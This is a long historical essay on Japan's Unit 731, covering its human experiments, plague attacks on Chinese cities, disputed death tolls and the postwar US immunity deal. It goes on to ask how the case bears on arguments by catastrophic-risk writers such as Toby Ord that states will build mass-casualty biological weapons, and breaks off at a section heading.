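# Unit 731 as evidence of what states will do with biological weapons

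## What Unit 731 did in China, and how many people it killed

Unit 731 was a secret unit of the Imperial Japanese Army that developed biological weapons and killed prisoners in medical experiments in occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, between 1936 and 1945. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin combined with a means of delivering it to do harm. The unit was based at Pingfang, near Harbin, and its official name was the Epidemic Prevention and Water Supply Department of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria. Under its founder, the army doctor Ishii Shirō, it also led field attacks that spread disease in Chinese towns. Most of its scientists never stood trial, because the United States gave them immunity in exchange for their data.

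Writers on catastrophic risk cite Unit 731 as evidence that governments will build and use weapons capable of mass killing. It therefore matters who paid for and approved the programme, as well as what it did, because a project that a few army doctors had hidden from their superiors would be poor evidence of what governments will do.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no system for verifying compliance. Japan signed it that year, according to *Japan*, the Federation of American Scientists' profile of the country's weapons programme.

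### How Ishii won the army's backing

Ishii took his medical degree at Kyoto Imperial University in 1920, joined the army as a surgeon and later earned a doctorate in microbiology. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) repeats the story that the signing of the Geneva Protocol first convinced him that Japan needed biological weapons. *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731’s Human Experimentation* (Johnson, 2021) points out that he also thought they were cheaper than conventional arms. Ishii toured laboratories in Europe and North America for two years, then came home to look for sponsors.

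Ishii found backers near the top of the army. The American historian Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, names Koizumi Chikahiko, a senior army doctor who secured Ishii a chair at the army's medical college in Tokyo; Nagata Tetsuzan, head of the Military Affairs Bureau, who got him out of trouble with the law; and Araki Sadao, the war minister. Koizumi had doubts about Ishii and once called him "a strange one", though good at his work. Ishii also belonged to several of the secret ultranationalist societies whose members, mostly middle-ranking officers, were using coup attempts and assassinations to impose their aims on the army and the government.

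In 1932, with the approval of the army's leaders, Ishii set up the Epidemic Prevention Research Laboratory in Tokyo to develop biological weapons. Harris dates his first secret experiments on people there to 1930. But Tokyo had too many onlookers for large-scale human experiments, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria gave him somewhere else to do them.

Ishii began what Tsuneishi describes as a feasibility study at Beiyinhe, a village south of Harbin. About ten doctors, all using false names, worked there with a staff of roughly a hundred, under the vice chief of staff of the Kwantung Army. From the autumn of 1933 they tried to find out whether the army could carry out human experiments in Manchuria and whether the results would be worth having. Harris estimates that they killed several hundred prisoners. Ishii closed the site after a prisoners' revolt and an unexplained explosion broke its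 secrecy in 1934 or 1935, and his superiors then gave him a much larger operation.

### Pingfang, and who authorised it

The oldest official document yet found on Unit 731 is a memo of 23 April 1936 from the chief of staff of the Kwantung Army to the vice minister of war, planning a new epidemic prevention department. The War Ministry's journal recorded an imperial hearing on the subject that May, and Harris cites an imperial decree of 1 August. The same decisions created Unit 100, which worked on diseases and poisons that affect animals and crops. They also prepared for a chemical weapons unit.

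The army finished the Pingfang complex in 1939. It had more than 150 buildings on about six square kilometres, including laboratories, two prisons, three crematoria, a library, schools for the staff's children and a swimming pool. Officials told local people that it was a lumber mill, which is why the researchers called their prisoners *maruta*, or logs.

Most of the new scientists came from civilian life. In the spring of 1938 eight junior academics arrived from Kyoto Imperial University: two bacteriologists, three pathologists, two physiologists and a specialist in animal experiments. According to Tsuneishi, five of the eight were pathologists or physiologists because the unit needed people who could interpret the results of human experiments. Professors in Tokyo and Kyoto did contract research for the network in their own laboratories. If Harris is right that recruiters showed university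 audiences films and photographs of human experiments, they did not hide what the work involved.

Sister units opened in Beijing, Nanjing and Guangzhou, and in Singapore after Japan took it in 1942. By the end of 1939 the network already employed 10,045 people, 4,898 of them in Tokyo and Pingfang. Harris estimates that the programme had more than 20,000 people at full strength and spent about $90 million a year, in 1998 dollars, on biological warfare research with human subjects.

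There is little doubt that the programme was army policy. The War Ministry handled the founding papers, and the high command in Tokyo funded the programme year after year. Members of the high command later denied knowing about the experiments, which is hard to believe of officers who signed for such large sums.

The evidence is weaker higher up the chain of command. Emperor Hirohito approved almost everything that his governments and armed forces put in front of him, and approving a department for epidemic prevention need not have meant approving what went on inside it. Harris is certain that he knew of some of the medical units' actions. One of his brothers attended vivisection demonstrations, and a cousin who served as the Kwantung Army's chief financial officer issued the permits to visit the camps. But Harris doubts that anyone told the emperor the full extent of the experiments, and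 the Japanese archives that might settle the matter are closed to scholars. *Archives* (Xu, 2025), a report in the state-run newspaper China Daily, presents Soviet interrogation records as proof of a "state crime". Russia supplied the records, and China published them in December 2025. According to Xu, they show that the unit grew bacteria to kill people and not to make vaccines, which supports the view that the cover story was false but does not settle what the emperor or the cabinet knew.

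The Kwantung Army also habitually ignored Tokyo. Its officers had started the seizure of Manchuria without permission, and by the mid-1930s the army had become, in Harris's judgement, a state within the state. The programme was still state policy by any ordinary test, because the army planned it, public money paid for it and the throne sanctioned the units that carried it out. But Japan was not a typical state, since its civilian politicians had largely lost control of their soldiers.

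### The experiments on prisoners

Military police sent prisoners to Pingfang without trial. Most were Chinese, and others were Russian, Korean or Mongolian. Some were captured guerrillas, and some were communists or other political prisoners. At Beiyinhe, Ishii's staff had used ordinary criminals when they ran short of such prisoners. One of the two prisons at Pingfang held women and children as well as men.

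The experiments were mainly meant to develop weapons. Researchers infected prisoners to follow the course of each disease and judge which ones would do most harm in war. At a proving ground at Anda, north of Harbin, they exposed prisoners to experimental bombs to find out whether the wounded would also fall ill. Other studies dealt with ordinary medical problems, such as frostbite, for an army that expected to fight the Soviet Union in winter. Johnson knows of no prisoner who came out alive. Whatever an experiment's purpose, staff killed the survivors once they had no further use for them, then dissected and cremated the bodies.

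Tsuneishi sorted some of the dead by cause, using an American report of December 1947 and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took back to Japan in July 1943. Together they account for 850 people. Plague killed 180 of them, cholera 135, epidemic haemorrhagic fever 101, tuberculosis 82, typhoid 63 and mustard gas 16. Another 66 specimens came from a plague epidemic in the city of Changchun, and some of these may have belonged to townspeople rather than prisoners. Only 403 of the 850 specimens were fit for medical use.

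Harris and Johnson disagree about whether any of this was competent science. Harris accepted the verdict of Murray Sanders, a postwar American investigator, that the experiments were "crude" and "ineffective". Johnson argues that the researchers followed the scientific method because they framed hypotheses, tested them on groups of prisoners and used the results to plan further tests and real attacks. That is a rather low standard, since Johnson does not count sample size among the marks of rigour, and one of the experiments offered in evidence involved five or six people. In any case, the army wanted weapons, and it became clear whether they worked only when the army used them.

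### The field attacks

Ishii's first opportunity came in the summer of 1939, when Japanese and Soviet forces fought at Nomonhan, on the border between Manchuria and Mongolia. That August his men contaminated a river that Soviet troops used for water. Few Soviet soldiers seem to have fallen ill. Tsuneishi believes that Ishii's group expected this but wanted a trial in combat anyway.

The number of Japanese casualties is uncertain. Tsuneishi records at least one soldier who died of typhoid caught during the operation, while Harris gives at least 1,300 Japanese casualties from the resulting epidemics and at least 40 deaths in the squads that carried out the operation. Harris also concedes that the leading authority on the battle disputes that Japan tested biological weapons extensively there. Ishii nevertheless persuaded his superiors that the tests had succeeded, and the emperor commended his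 unit.

Attacks on Chinese cities followed in 1940. On 27 October, aircraft released plague over the centre of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. The attackers hoped the disease would spread quickly from person to person in such a crowded place. The first victim died on 30 October, and by 3 November, when doctors identified the disease, 37 people had died. The city authorities walled off the worst-affected blocks, moved the residents out, vaccinated most of the population and finally burned the quarter down. The last two victims died on 2 December.

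Two Ningbo researchers later traced the dead one by one and published a list of 106 names in 1994. Harris gives a figure of 100, from official Chinese records, and adds that many other deaths went uncounted in the confusion. This attack is the best documented, but accounts still differ on whether heavy bombers came at seven in the morning or a single plane came late in the afternoon.

The attack on Ningbo was a catastrophe for the people who lived there, but Tsuneishi argues that it was a failure for the Japanese army, which had risked heavy bombers on a low run over the city for a result that ordinary bombing could have matched. An attack on the inland city of Jinhua a month later caused no outbreak. In February 1941 Ishii admitted to his superior that deliberately spreading an infectious disease was harder than he had thought.

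The attacks continued in 1941. In November a plane released plague over Changde, a centre of trade and communications in Hunan province. Harris says the operation involved about a hundred members of Unit 731, thirty of them bacteriologists, and followed earlier raids that spring. The Chinese authorities had learned from the year before, and Tsuneishi says they kept casualties in single figures. A columnist in the state-run China Daily puts the deaths at more than 10,400. The gap is too large to be an ordinary miscount. Most likely, Tsuneishi is counting people who fell ill in the city soon after the raid, while the columnist includes plague deaths across the surrounding countryside over a much longer period.

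The army first used these weapons on the scale of a combat operation in the Zhejiang-Jiangxi campaign, which began in the spring of 1942. Former members of the unit later testified that the plan was to contaminate ground from which Japanese troops were withdrawing, so that Chinese soldiers would fall sick when they moved back in. Japanese troops also entered contaminated areas, and more than 10,000 of them became casualties, mostly from cholera. More than 1,700 died. These figures come from a Japanese medic captured by American forces in 1944, who had seen the statistics at the water supply department's headquarters in Nanjing. The medic thought the true number of deaths was considerably higher, because officials there tended to reduce unwelcome figures.

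The evidence doesn't support Tsuneishi's claim that all the victims of this operation were Japanese soldiers. A Japanese headquarters counted its own sick but had no reason to count Chinese villagers, and Tsuneishi gives no estimate for them.

After this the general staff lost all confidence in the existing biological weapons, but it kept the programme open and asked for a weapon that would not harm its own troops. Unit 731 had a new bomb ready by the end of 1944 and was preparing to supply it with plague in the first months of 1945.

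### How many people died

The usual figure for the prisoners killed at Pingfang is 3,000, and it comes largely from Kawashima Kiyoshi, a major general who had run one of the unit's divisions. He told a Soviet court at Khabarovsk in 1949 that the unit received 500 to 600 prisoners a year and that at least about 600 a year died. Six hundred a year for the five years from 1940 to 1945 makes 3,000. The annual rate and the total are therefore a single piece of evidence, and it came from a defendant in Soviet custody.

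There is still good reason to treat 3,000 as a minimum. Tsuneishi's 850 specimens go up only to July 1943 and exclude the people killed in the bomb tests, so the total could be several times larger. Kawashima did not claim to know how many had died before 1940, and the estimate covers neither Beiyinhe nor the sister units.

Harris tries to fill those gaps and estimates 10,000 to 12,000 deaths across all the sites from 1930 onwards, calling this a most conservative estimate. There is some support for parts of the total, such as at least 300 deaths in Beijing and hundreds in Nanjing. Much of the rest is based on Harris's judgement that thousands more must have died at Pingfang before 1941 and at the smaller stations, for which no count survives.

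Published totals that include deaths from the field attacks range from about 200,000 to more than 300,000. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives the higher figure in *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026), without stating a basis for it. A column in China Daily (2025), which argues that most published figures are far too low, gives more detail. It attributes 210,000 cholera deaths in Yunnan province to Japanese germ warfare, and a further 200,000 deaths in 1943. Those two figures alone add up to 410,000. The high totals thus depend on counting whole epidemics as the result of attacks.

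| Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | People whose specimens the unit held by July 1943 | Specimen records, compiled by Tsuneishi |
| 500 to 600 a year | Prisoners killed at Pingfang | Kawashima's testimony in 1949 |
| About 3,000 | Prisoners killed at Pingfang, 1940 to 1945 | The same testimony, multiplied by five years |
| 10,000 to 12,000 | Prisoners killed at all sites, 1930 to 1945 | Extrapolation by Harris |
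| 106 | Plague deaths at Ningbo, 1940 | List of names published in 1994 |
| 200,000 to more than 300,000 | All deaths from field attacks | Mainly the attribution of large epidemics to the attacks |

Some of those epidemics may well have begun with an attack. But plague and cholera were common in China before the war, and the war itself spread them, as armies and refugees moved through districts with little clean water and few doctors. The total should include deaths from outbreaks that an attack started, even after the disease reached the next province, but not deaths from disease that would have come anyway. Nobody at the time kept records that would allow a historian to separate the two.

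The deaths continued after the war. An essay published by Montana State University attributes more than 20,000 plague deaths in 22 counties to infected rats that escaped when the Japanese destroyed Pingfang. If that is right, Unit 731 caused these deaths, but not through a field attack, and it may be unclear whether a given death toll includes them.

As the war ended, the Japanese army deliberately burned almost all the records of the experiments and left no prisoners to testify. Much of what historians know therefore comes from what the perpetrators told Soviet prosecutors, American scientists or, decades later, interviewers. An estimate of at least 3,000 prisoners killed is defensible. There is no comparable figure for the field attacks. The published totals are 2,000 to 3,000 times the number of dead whom researchers have named at Ningbo, and the true number could be almost anywhere between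 the two.

New material is still appearing, mostly through Chinese institutions and state media. In August 2026 the museum at the Pingfang site released 185 pages of personnel files on 156 members of the unit's branch at Hailar, near the Soviet and Mongolian borders. The forms, which the men filled in for the Japanese welfare ministry when they were demobilised, list their names, ranks, duties, transfers and postwar whereabouts. Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military’s cover-up* (2026), another state-media report, describes Hailar as one of five branches and as a forward base for possible biological warfare against the Soviet Union.

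According to the museum's researcher, Jin Shicheng, the files show that the army enlisted some of the men under the names of ordinary infantry units and trained them for three months at Unit 731's headquarters before posting them to Hailar. Soviet forces captured 145 of the 156, and a court in Khabarovsk tried four of them in 1950, after the better-known trial of December 1949.

The museum also released a 70-minute interview, recorded in 2016, with Tanizaki Hitoshi, a former medic at the branch. Tanizaki said that one section had cultivated bacteria and another had tested water sources, and that the branch set fire to all its buildings as it retreated. Xinhua presents the files and the interview as part of a solid chain of evidence. The forms deserve more weight than the interview because Japanese servicemen completed them for their own government soon after the events, while Tanizaki spoke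 about seventy years later. The forms strengthen the case that the army organised the programme and worked to conceal it, but they add no evidence about how many people it killed.

The physical evidence is harder to interpret. People's Daily's *New findings further expose Japanese troops' wartime atrocities in China* (2026), a Xinhua report on a symposium held in Harbin that November, mentions soil tests at Pingfang that, according to the researchers, confirm anthrax weapons work there. It also reports that scientists found a cholera toxin gene in the skulls of 41 victims unearthed in Nanjing, where one of Unit 731's sister units had its laboratories. A speaker at the symposium called this solid evidence of human experiments. The finding fits what former members of the Nanjing unit have admitted, but the gene can show only that the 41 carried cholera, which many people in wartime China caught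 naturally.

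## Why the United States gave immunity in exchange for the data

The United States had its own biological weapons programme by the end of the war, but its scientists had tested their agents only on animals. According to Johnson, they also did not know how to deliver a disease to its target or whether anyone could carry out such an attack in the field. Unit 731 had worked on all of this. But when American investigators reached Japan in 1945, the unit's scientists described their work as defensive and denied experimenting on people.

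### How the deal took shape

Lieutenant Colonel Murray Sanders led the first inquiry. According to CovertAction Magazine, an outlet fiercely critical of American foreign policy, Sanders recommended promising Naitō Ryōichi, one of Ishii's colleagues, that nobody involved in biological weapons would face trial for war crimes. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, agreed on condition that the scientists gave their data to the United States alone. If this account is right, the Americans offered immunity before they established what the scientists had done to their prisoners.

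The promise produced little information at first. Ishii told his interrogators that he used to think up problems and assign experts to them, so he did not know the details of any experiment.

The United States also faced pressure from the Soviet Union. Soviet forces had captured members of the unit in Manchuria, and in 1946 the Soviet prosecutor at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal gave the main evidence to his American counterpart (Reed, 2006, *The United States and the Japanese Mengele*). The Soviets also wanted to question Japanese officers. Washington agreed in a paper dated 10 February 1947, which the National Archives catalogues as *Message from J. B. Cresap, Commander of U.S. Navy* (1947). But American investigators told Ishii to give the Soviets nothing of value.

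In 1947 Ishii offered to tell the Americans more if they guaranteed him immunity in writing. The investigator by then was Norbert Fell, a specialist from the biological warfare centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Fell had people connected with the unit write up their results, and in June he completed a report on Japanese biological warfare against humans.

The question of what to do with these men went to the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, through which three departments in Washington settled occupation policy. In a report quoted in China Daily's *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, the committee called the Japanese data "of such importance to national security as to far outweigh" the value of prosecution. It reached that view knowingly, as its papers included an affidavit by Karasawa Tomio, a major in Unit 731 whom the Soviets later put on trial.

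The Americans also paid for the data. In 2005 Tsuneishi found two memoranda from July 1947 in the US National Archives, both by Brigadier General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's head of intelligence. Willoughby reported spending no more than 150,000 to 200,000 yen on cash payments, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills, and on board for people searching for buried evidence. Reed puts this at about $2,000 at 2006 exchange rates, though it bought far more in occupied Japan. Willoughby called it "a mere pittance" for the results of twenty years' research.

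Willoughby wrote the memoranda partly to complain that Washington was restricting the secret fund his section had used to pay the scientists. He warned his superior, General S. J. Chamberlin, that without more money the scientists would become harder to persuade.

### What the Americans promised and what they let happen

Ishii asked for a signed grant of immunity, but none of the American papers described above is one. MacArthur accepted Sanders's recommendation. Later investigators assured the scientists that they wanted the information for scientific purposes and would not use it to prosecute them. The committee judged that the data mattered more than a trial, and Willoughby's section spent the money. These were deliberate acts by officials with authority, but they did not amount to a formal pardon.

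The rest of the protection came from inaction. Prosecutors at the Tokyo trial brought no charges against Ishii's group, and nobody showed the judges the evidence. Investigators stopped pursuing the crimes once the scientists began to cooperate, according to Johnson, whose sources include William Cunliffe's 2006 guide to the American records, compiled for the US National Archives. Ishii lived on a retirement pension until he died in 1959. Others in the group ran medical institutions or went into the drug industry.

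In a telegram of 22 June 1947, the War Department asked the legal section at MacArthur's headquarters for everything it had on possible violations of the laws of war by Ishii's group. According to the summary in the University of Virginia Law Library's *WAR 80671* (1947), the War Department also stated that the evidence the section then held "does not warrant" charges or a trial. Yet Fell's report, which covered experiments on human beings in some detail, dates from the same month. The lawyers had little evidence at least partly because intelligence officers held the best of it and wanted it for another purpose.

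The lawyers knew at least something about the unit, because the tribunal's International Prosecution Section had run its own inquiries and collected detailed statements from scientists who had broken with it. Reed says some of the section's papers went to President Truman in 1947, but no record has emerged of what Truman thought of them. B. V. A. Röling, a Dutch judge at the tribunal, learned of the affair only decades later. In 1981 he wrote of his bitterness that the American government had kept "centrally ordered" crimes of the worst kind from the court.

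### The trial at Khabarovsk

The Soviet Union held its own trial at Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, in December 1949. The twelve defendants ranged in rank from private to general. FEPOW Community's *Biological Warfare Unit 731 in the United States*, a page on an amateur history site, lists among them Kawashima Kiyoshi, who had run the unit's production department, and Satō Shunji, head of its Guangzhou branch. At least one defendant, Takahashi Takaatsu, was the Kwantung Army's chief veterinary officer, although the University of Virginia describes all twelve as members of Unit 731. The court convicted them all and sentenced them to between two and 25 years.

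When the Soviet newspaper Izvestia demanded Ishii's arrest as well, MacArthur dismissed the trial as "false communist propaganda". Western newspapers mostly ignored it. Suspicion was reasonable, since Soviet courts had a long record of staged trials and extracted confessions, and Moscow had an interest in embarrassing the Americans. But in 1947 MacArthur's own intelligence staff had paid for accounts of the same experiments. Moscow published the proceedings in English in 1950, but they attracted little notice in the West until 1981, when the American journalist John Powell drew on them for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

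Historians now rely heavily on the Khabarovsk testimony. Johnson's argument and the usual estimate of 3,000 dead at Pingfang both depend on it. Other sources give good support for the main facts. The Soviet court had captured Japanese documents, including a 1940 railway waybill for forty men travelling with secret equipment. Fell's report, which came from men in American hands, contains much of the same information. In 2001 a former member of the unit told a Tokyo court that he had washed the bodies of prisoners killed in plague experiments. The court ruled in 2002 that the Japanese military had experimented on prisoners and waged biological warfare (KNKX, 2025), but it refused the Chinese plaintiffs compensation.

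The testimony is much less reliable on how well the weapons worked. A defendant might exaggerate to satisfy his captors, and many of the statements about success only repeat what Ishii had told his subordinates. According to China Daily, the Soviet files that China released in December 2025 include internal correspondence as well as interrogation records, so historians may be able to compare what the prisoners first said with what they told the court.

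### What the data were worth

American officials disagreed about how valuable the data were. Willoughby told Washington that the material on human experiments might prove "invaluable", and described one report as the only information of its kind in the world. Fell, who knew the subject, found the human results "somewhat fragmentary", because no experiment had used enough people to support a statistical conclusion. *New Facts about US Payoff to Japan’s Biological Warfare Unit 731* (Tsuneishi, 2005) argues that Willoughby's section talked up the data to protect its secret fund, and that historians have since mistaken those claims for a scientific assessment.

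Tsuneishi suspects the exaggeration went further. The Americans obtained three long dissection reports, on anthrax, glanders (mainly a disease of horses) and plague, and some American scholars have called them undeniable proof of human experiments. Tsuneishi accepts this for the anthrax and glanders reports, which describe the dead like laboratory animals, without names or initials. The plague report identifies its subjects by initials, age and sex, and he believes it records an investigation of a natural outbreak in Manchuria in 1940. Willoughby's staff may have let Washington think it, too, recorded experiments. Tsuneishi does not doubt that the unit experimented with plague on prisoners, since Fell's report describes such experiments at length.

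Historians have broadly supported Fell's complaint about numbers. Harris concluded that the data were at best of minor significance. According to Johnson, Till Bärnighausen found that most of the experiments lacked scientific rigour, except those on mustard gas, freezing and tuberculosis, where the researchers had collected their data reliably. Mustard gas is a chemical weapon and freezing is a medical problem, so two of the three exceptions were of little use to a country that wanted biological weapons.

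Johnson disputes both verdicts. In his account, the unit applied what it learned from prisoners in three field attacks, at Ningbo in 1940, at Changde in 1941 and in the campaign of 1942. He says it therefore gave the Americans the human results, delivery methods and field trials they were looking for. He also quotes an American official, the chief of basic sciences, who wrote in 1947 that the evidence had "greatly supplemented and amplified" earlier knowledge.

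Part of this is supported by evidence that doesn't depend on a Soviet court. A Chinese medical article preserved in the American files records 99 plague deaths at Ningbo over 34 days and another 21 in a second town in the same province. The unit had plainly started epidemics, and an American scientist would have wanted to know how.

The claim that the experiments led to the attacks is weaker. The bombs that the unit tested on prisoners failed, and it used a different method at Ningbo and Changde. Johnson concedes that the Khabarovsk testimony contains no extensive account of human trials of that method. Fell's report has a section on similar experiments, which helps Johnson's case, but it doesn't show that those experiments came before the attacks or shaped them.

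Johnson's evidence that the attacks succeeded is weaker still. For Changde he relies on the colonel who led the mission and on praise from Ishii. For 1942 he relies on Ishii again and on a scientist who answered "yes" when a Soviet examiner asked whether epidemics had followed. Ishii had strong reason to claim success because he needed the high command's support, and he had a film made of the 1940 expedition to show them. Johnson does not mention the thousands of Japanese soldiers who fell ill in 1942, or Ishii's private admission in 1941 that epidemics were harder to start than he had expected. He also cites a 1944 Japanese army report that the Americans intercepted as a sign that other units had adopted successful methods, but the sentence he quotes only predicts great results from bacterial sabotage.

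Johnson's argument, however, requires only modest success. By "adequate" field trials he means proof that an army could mount such an attack, and the unit had provided that proof. Even if the data were poor science and a poor guide to winning a war, the Americans could still learn things from them that they could not learn any other way.

It is harder to say how the Americans used the data. American researchers openly compared results from Nazi freezing experiments at Dachau with records from downed military pilots, but there is no equally clear example of their using the Japanese material. During the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping infected insects, a method much like Unit 731's. The United States admitted having biological weapons but denied using them, and Johnson finds no conclusive scientific evidence that it did.

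### What Washington wanted

American officials believed the data was valuable, and they protected men whom they could have put on trial. Their belief matters more than the quality of the data for judging what governments will do.

A more sympathetic explanation is that a government that expects to face biological weapons needs to know what they do to people, if only to make vaccines and treat casualties. By 1947 the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, which held members of the unit prisoner and wanted more of them. The historian Barak Kushner says in KUOW's *New details emerge about Japan's notorious WWII germ warfare program* that the Americans wanted the data and did not want the Soviets to have it. An open trial would have revealed the results to every government with a seat at the tribunal, including the Soviet Union.

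Fear of the Soviets explains the secrecy well, as well as the order to Ishii to hold back under questioning. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviets already held Kawashima and Karasawa and could learn a good deal from them. Besides securing silence, the Americans commissioned reports and funded a search for buried evidence, which makes sense only if they meant to use what they found.

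The defensive explanation is harder to test, because the same facts about infection can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. But Willoughby ranked the material by its value for the "future development" of the American biological warfare programme, and his list included the field trials in China. Some of the officials involved may have thought only of defence, but the programme that received the data went on developing weapons until President Nixon renounced them in 1969.

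In one respect, the deal is weaker evidence than Japan's own conduct, because acquiring data is much less extreme than attacking a city. The Americans also observed a limit on human experimentation that Ishii had ignored. One official justification for the bargain, quoted by Johnson, was that American laboratories could not produce such results "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". American officials were nevertheless willing to use results that others had obtained by killing people.

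In another respect, the deal is stronger evidence than Japan's programme. Japan's government had lost control of its army in the 1930s, so the programme may reveal little about governments in general. The United States in 1947 was a democracy at peace, with civilians in charge, and its decision went through a committee that included the State Department as well as the armed services. It still put knowledge of biological weapons ahead of punishing mass murder, although it kept the deal from its own public.

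## The case that states will build catastrophic biological weapons

Japan's army spread plague and cholera among civilians, and the United States then protected the men responsible so that it could have their results. As far as anyone knows, neither government wanted a weapon that could endanger the whole of humanity. But some writers on catastrophic risk treat such cases as a warning about state willingness, meaning a government's readiness to fund, develop or use a weapon that could kill on a mass scale. Their argument, pieced together from several works, runs like this:

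1. States have repeatedly built biological weapons.
2. At least one state used them on civilians on a large scale.
3. Treaties did not stop other states from building them.
4. Advances in biotechnology are increasing the harm that a willing state could do.
5. So there is a real danger that a state will build a far worse weapon than any that has existed so far.

Unit 731 is the main evidence that a state has used biological weapons on civilians, and one of many examples of states building them. It is weaker evidence on whether treaties restrain states, because Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and it is no evidence on modern biotechnology, because the unit's scientists worked with naturally occurring diseases.

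The conclusion does not strictly follow, because all four premises could be true even if no government ever wanted a weapon that might kill its own people. The argument is about probability, and its strength depends on how often states have done these things and how much further a future government might go.

### How many states have built them

Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, cites the widest count. That study covered the 44 countries suspected of having a biological weapons programme since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had one, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Suspicion was therefore probably wrong in about two cases out of five, so accusations today deserve some caution.

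Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used a shorter list, taken from two academic histories.

| State | Years of offensive programme |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1915–1918 |
| Soviet Union | 1920–1992 |
| France | 1921–1926, 1935–1940, 1947–1972 |
| United Kingdom | 1925–1957 |
| Canada | 1925–1969 |
| Japan | 1931–1945 |
| Hungary | 1938–1944 |
| United States | 1942–1969 |
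| Poland | 1945–1960 (end date uncertain) |
| Iraq | 1974–1990 |
| South Africa | 1981–1994 |

Based on these dates, at least one state had a biological weapons programme in every year from 1920 to 1994. The list also partly answers the objection that Japan was a special case because its politicians had lost control of the army, since Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States were democracies and built biological weapons too.

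Using the weapons was less common. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, including outbreaks connected to biological warfare. Few of the well-known cases killed many people. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Unit 731 among five attacks and programmes, and reports that it killed "thousands and potentially many more". Private individuals or a religious movement carried out two of the other four. The remaining two are the British attempt to spread smallpox among Native Americans at Fort Pitt in 1763, which may not have worked, and South Africa's Project Coast, for which the guide describes aims but no victims. The claim that states will use such weapons on civilians on a large scale therefore depends heavily on what Japan did in one war.

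### What the treaties did not prevent

The Geneva Protocol restricted only the use of biological weapons in war, so states could still develop, produce and stockpile them (NTI, *The INTENT Framework*, 2025). The British and American programmes of the Second World War did not break the Protocol.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then continued its programme for almost twenty years. South Africa and Iraq also had programmes after 1972. The 80,000 Hours guide dates Project Coast, the South African programme, to the 1960s and 1970s, which would put much of it before the treaty. Millett and Snyder-Beattie date it to 1981 to 1994, which fits better with South Africa's admission, after apartheid, that it had broken the convention.

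Most of the states that once had biological weapons programmes had given them up by the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Treaties failed to stop some states, but it would be wrong to conclude that they made no difference. It is hard to tell, though, whether governments gave up these weapons because of the convention or joined it because they had already lost interest in them.

### What Toby Ord says about Japan

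The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a much-quoted estimate of the danger in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Ord mentions Japan's programme in a box in chapter 5, but not as proof that states are willing to use biological weapons.

The authorised Japanese translation, *'Future risks' chapter of The Precipice, Introduction and 'Pandemics' section*, includes a box on information hazards, which are facts or ideas that become dangerous when they spread. In it, Ord writes that a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired the Japanese programme, which later used bubonic plague against China. The Japanese reasoned that these weapons must be powerful if the Western powers had gone to the trouble of outlawing them. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin,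 Koehler and Harris, 2020) paraphrases the passage in English the same way. Ord's other example is al-Qaeda, which took up biological weapons after hearing Western warnings about how powerful and easy to make they were.

In Ord's book, Japan is an example of how a ban can draw attention to the weapon it forbids. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on treaties, but the evidence is thin. It is a story about Ishii's motives, which Tsuneishi repeats as a story, and Ishii also liked the weapons because they were cheap. The story does not explain why senior officers agreed to pay for them.

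Ord's main example of a state programme is the Soviet one. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), which disputes Ord's estimate, quotes the passage in full. At its height the programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. They worked on plague, smallpox, anthrax and tularaemia, and tried to make diseases more infectious, more lethal and harder to treat or vaccinate against. The Soviet stockpile reportedly included more than 20 tons of smallpox and of plague. The programme went well beyond anything at Pingfang in scale and ambition, and it is much better evidence of what a state with modern science might attempt.

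Ord concedes that there is no evidence that any state has deliberately tried to create a pathogen that threatens all of humanity. He argues that deterrence could still push a superpower or a rogue state in that direction, because a government might want a weapon terrible enough to deter any attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the same concession and the same argument three years earlier.

The rest of Ord's case concerns technology. Biologists can now build a virus from its written genetic code. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and $500 million to read the human genome, and 15 years later a laboratory could read one within an hour for less than $1,000. Cheaper tools probably matter most to small groups, since a state that wanted good biologists could always hire them. States gain more from the new techniques, which let scientists design traits that nature would be unlikely to produce.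 In *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history’s worst-case scenarios*, an edited extract from the book, Ord leaves out the Japanese and Soviet programmes but still names "misuse by states or small groups" as the main biological threat to humanity's survival.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 over the next century, against 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. Humans have survived natural diseases for about 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk must be low. The same reasoning does not apply to a pathogen designed to kill, because evolution favours diseases that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them spread.

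Ord's 1 in 30 is best read as an overall judgement, since he does not build it up from separate figures for each source. He told Wiblin and colleagues that, over the century, small groups bent on killing everyone probably account for more of it than biological warfare between nations, which would put the share from states below 1 in 60. He also said then that not much of the risk came from research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. But *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after the book, describes this research as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most.

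### Turning past attacks into a probability

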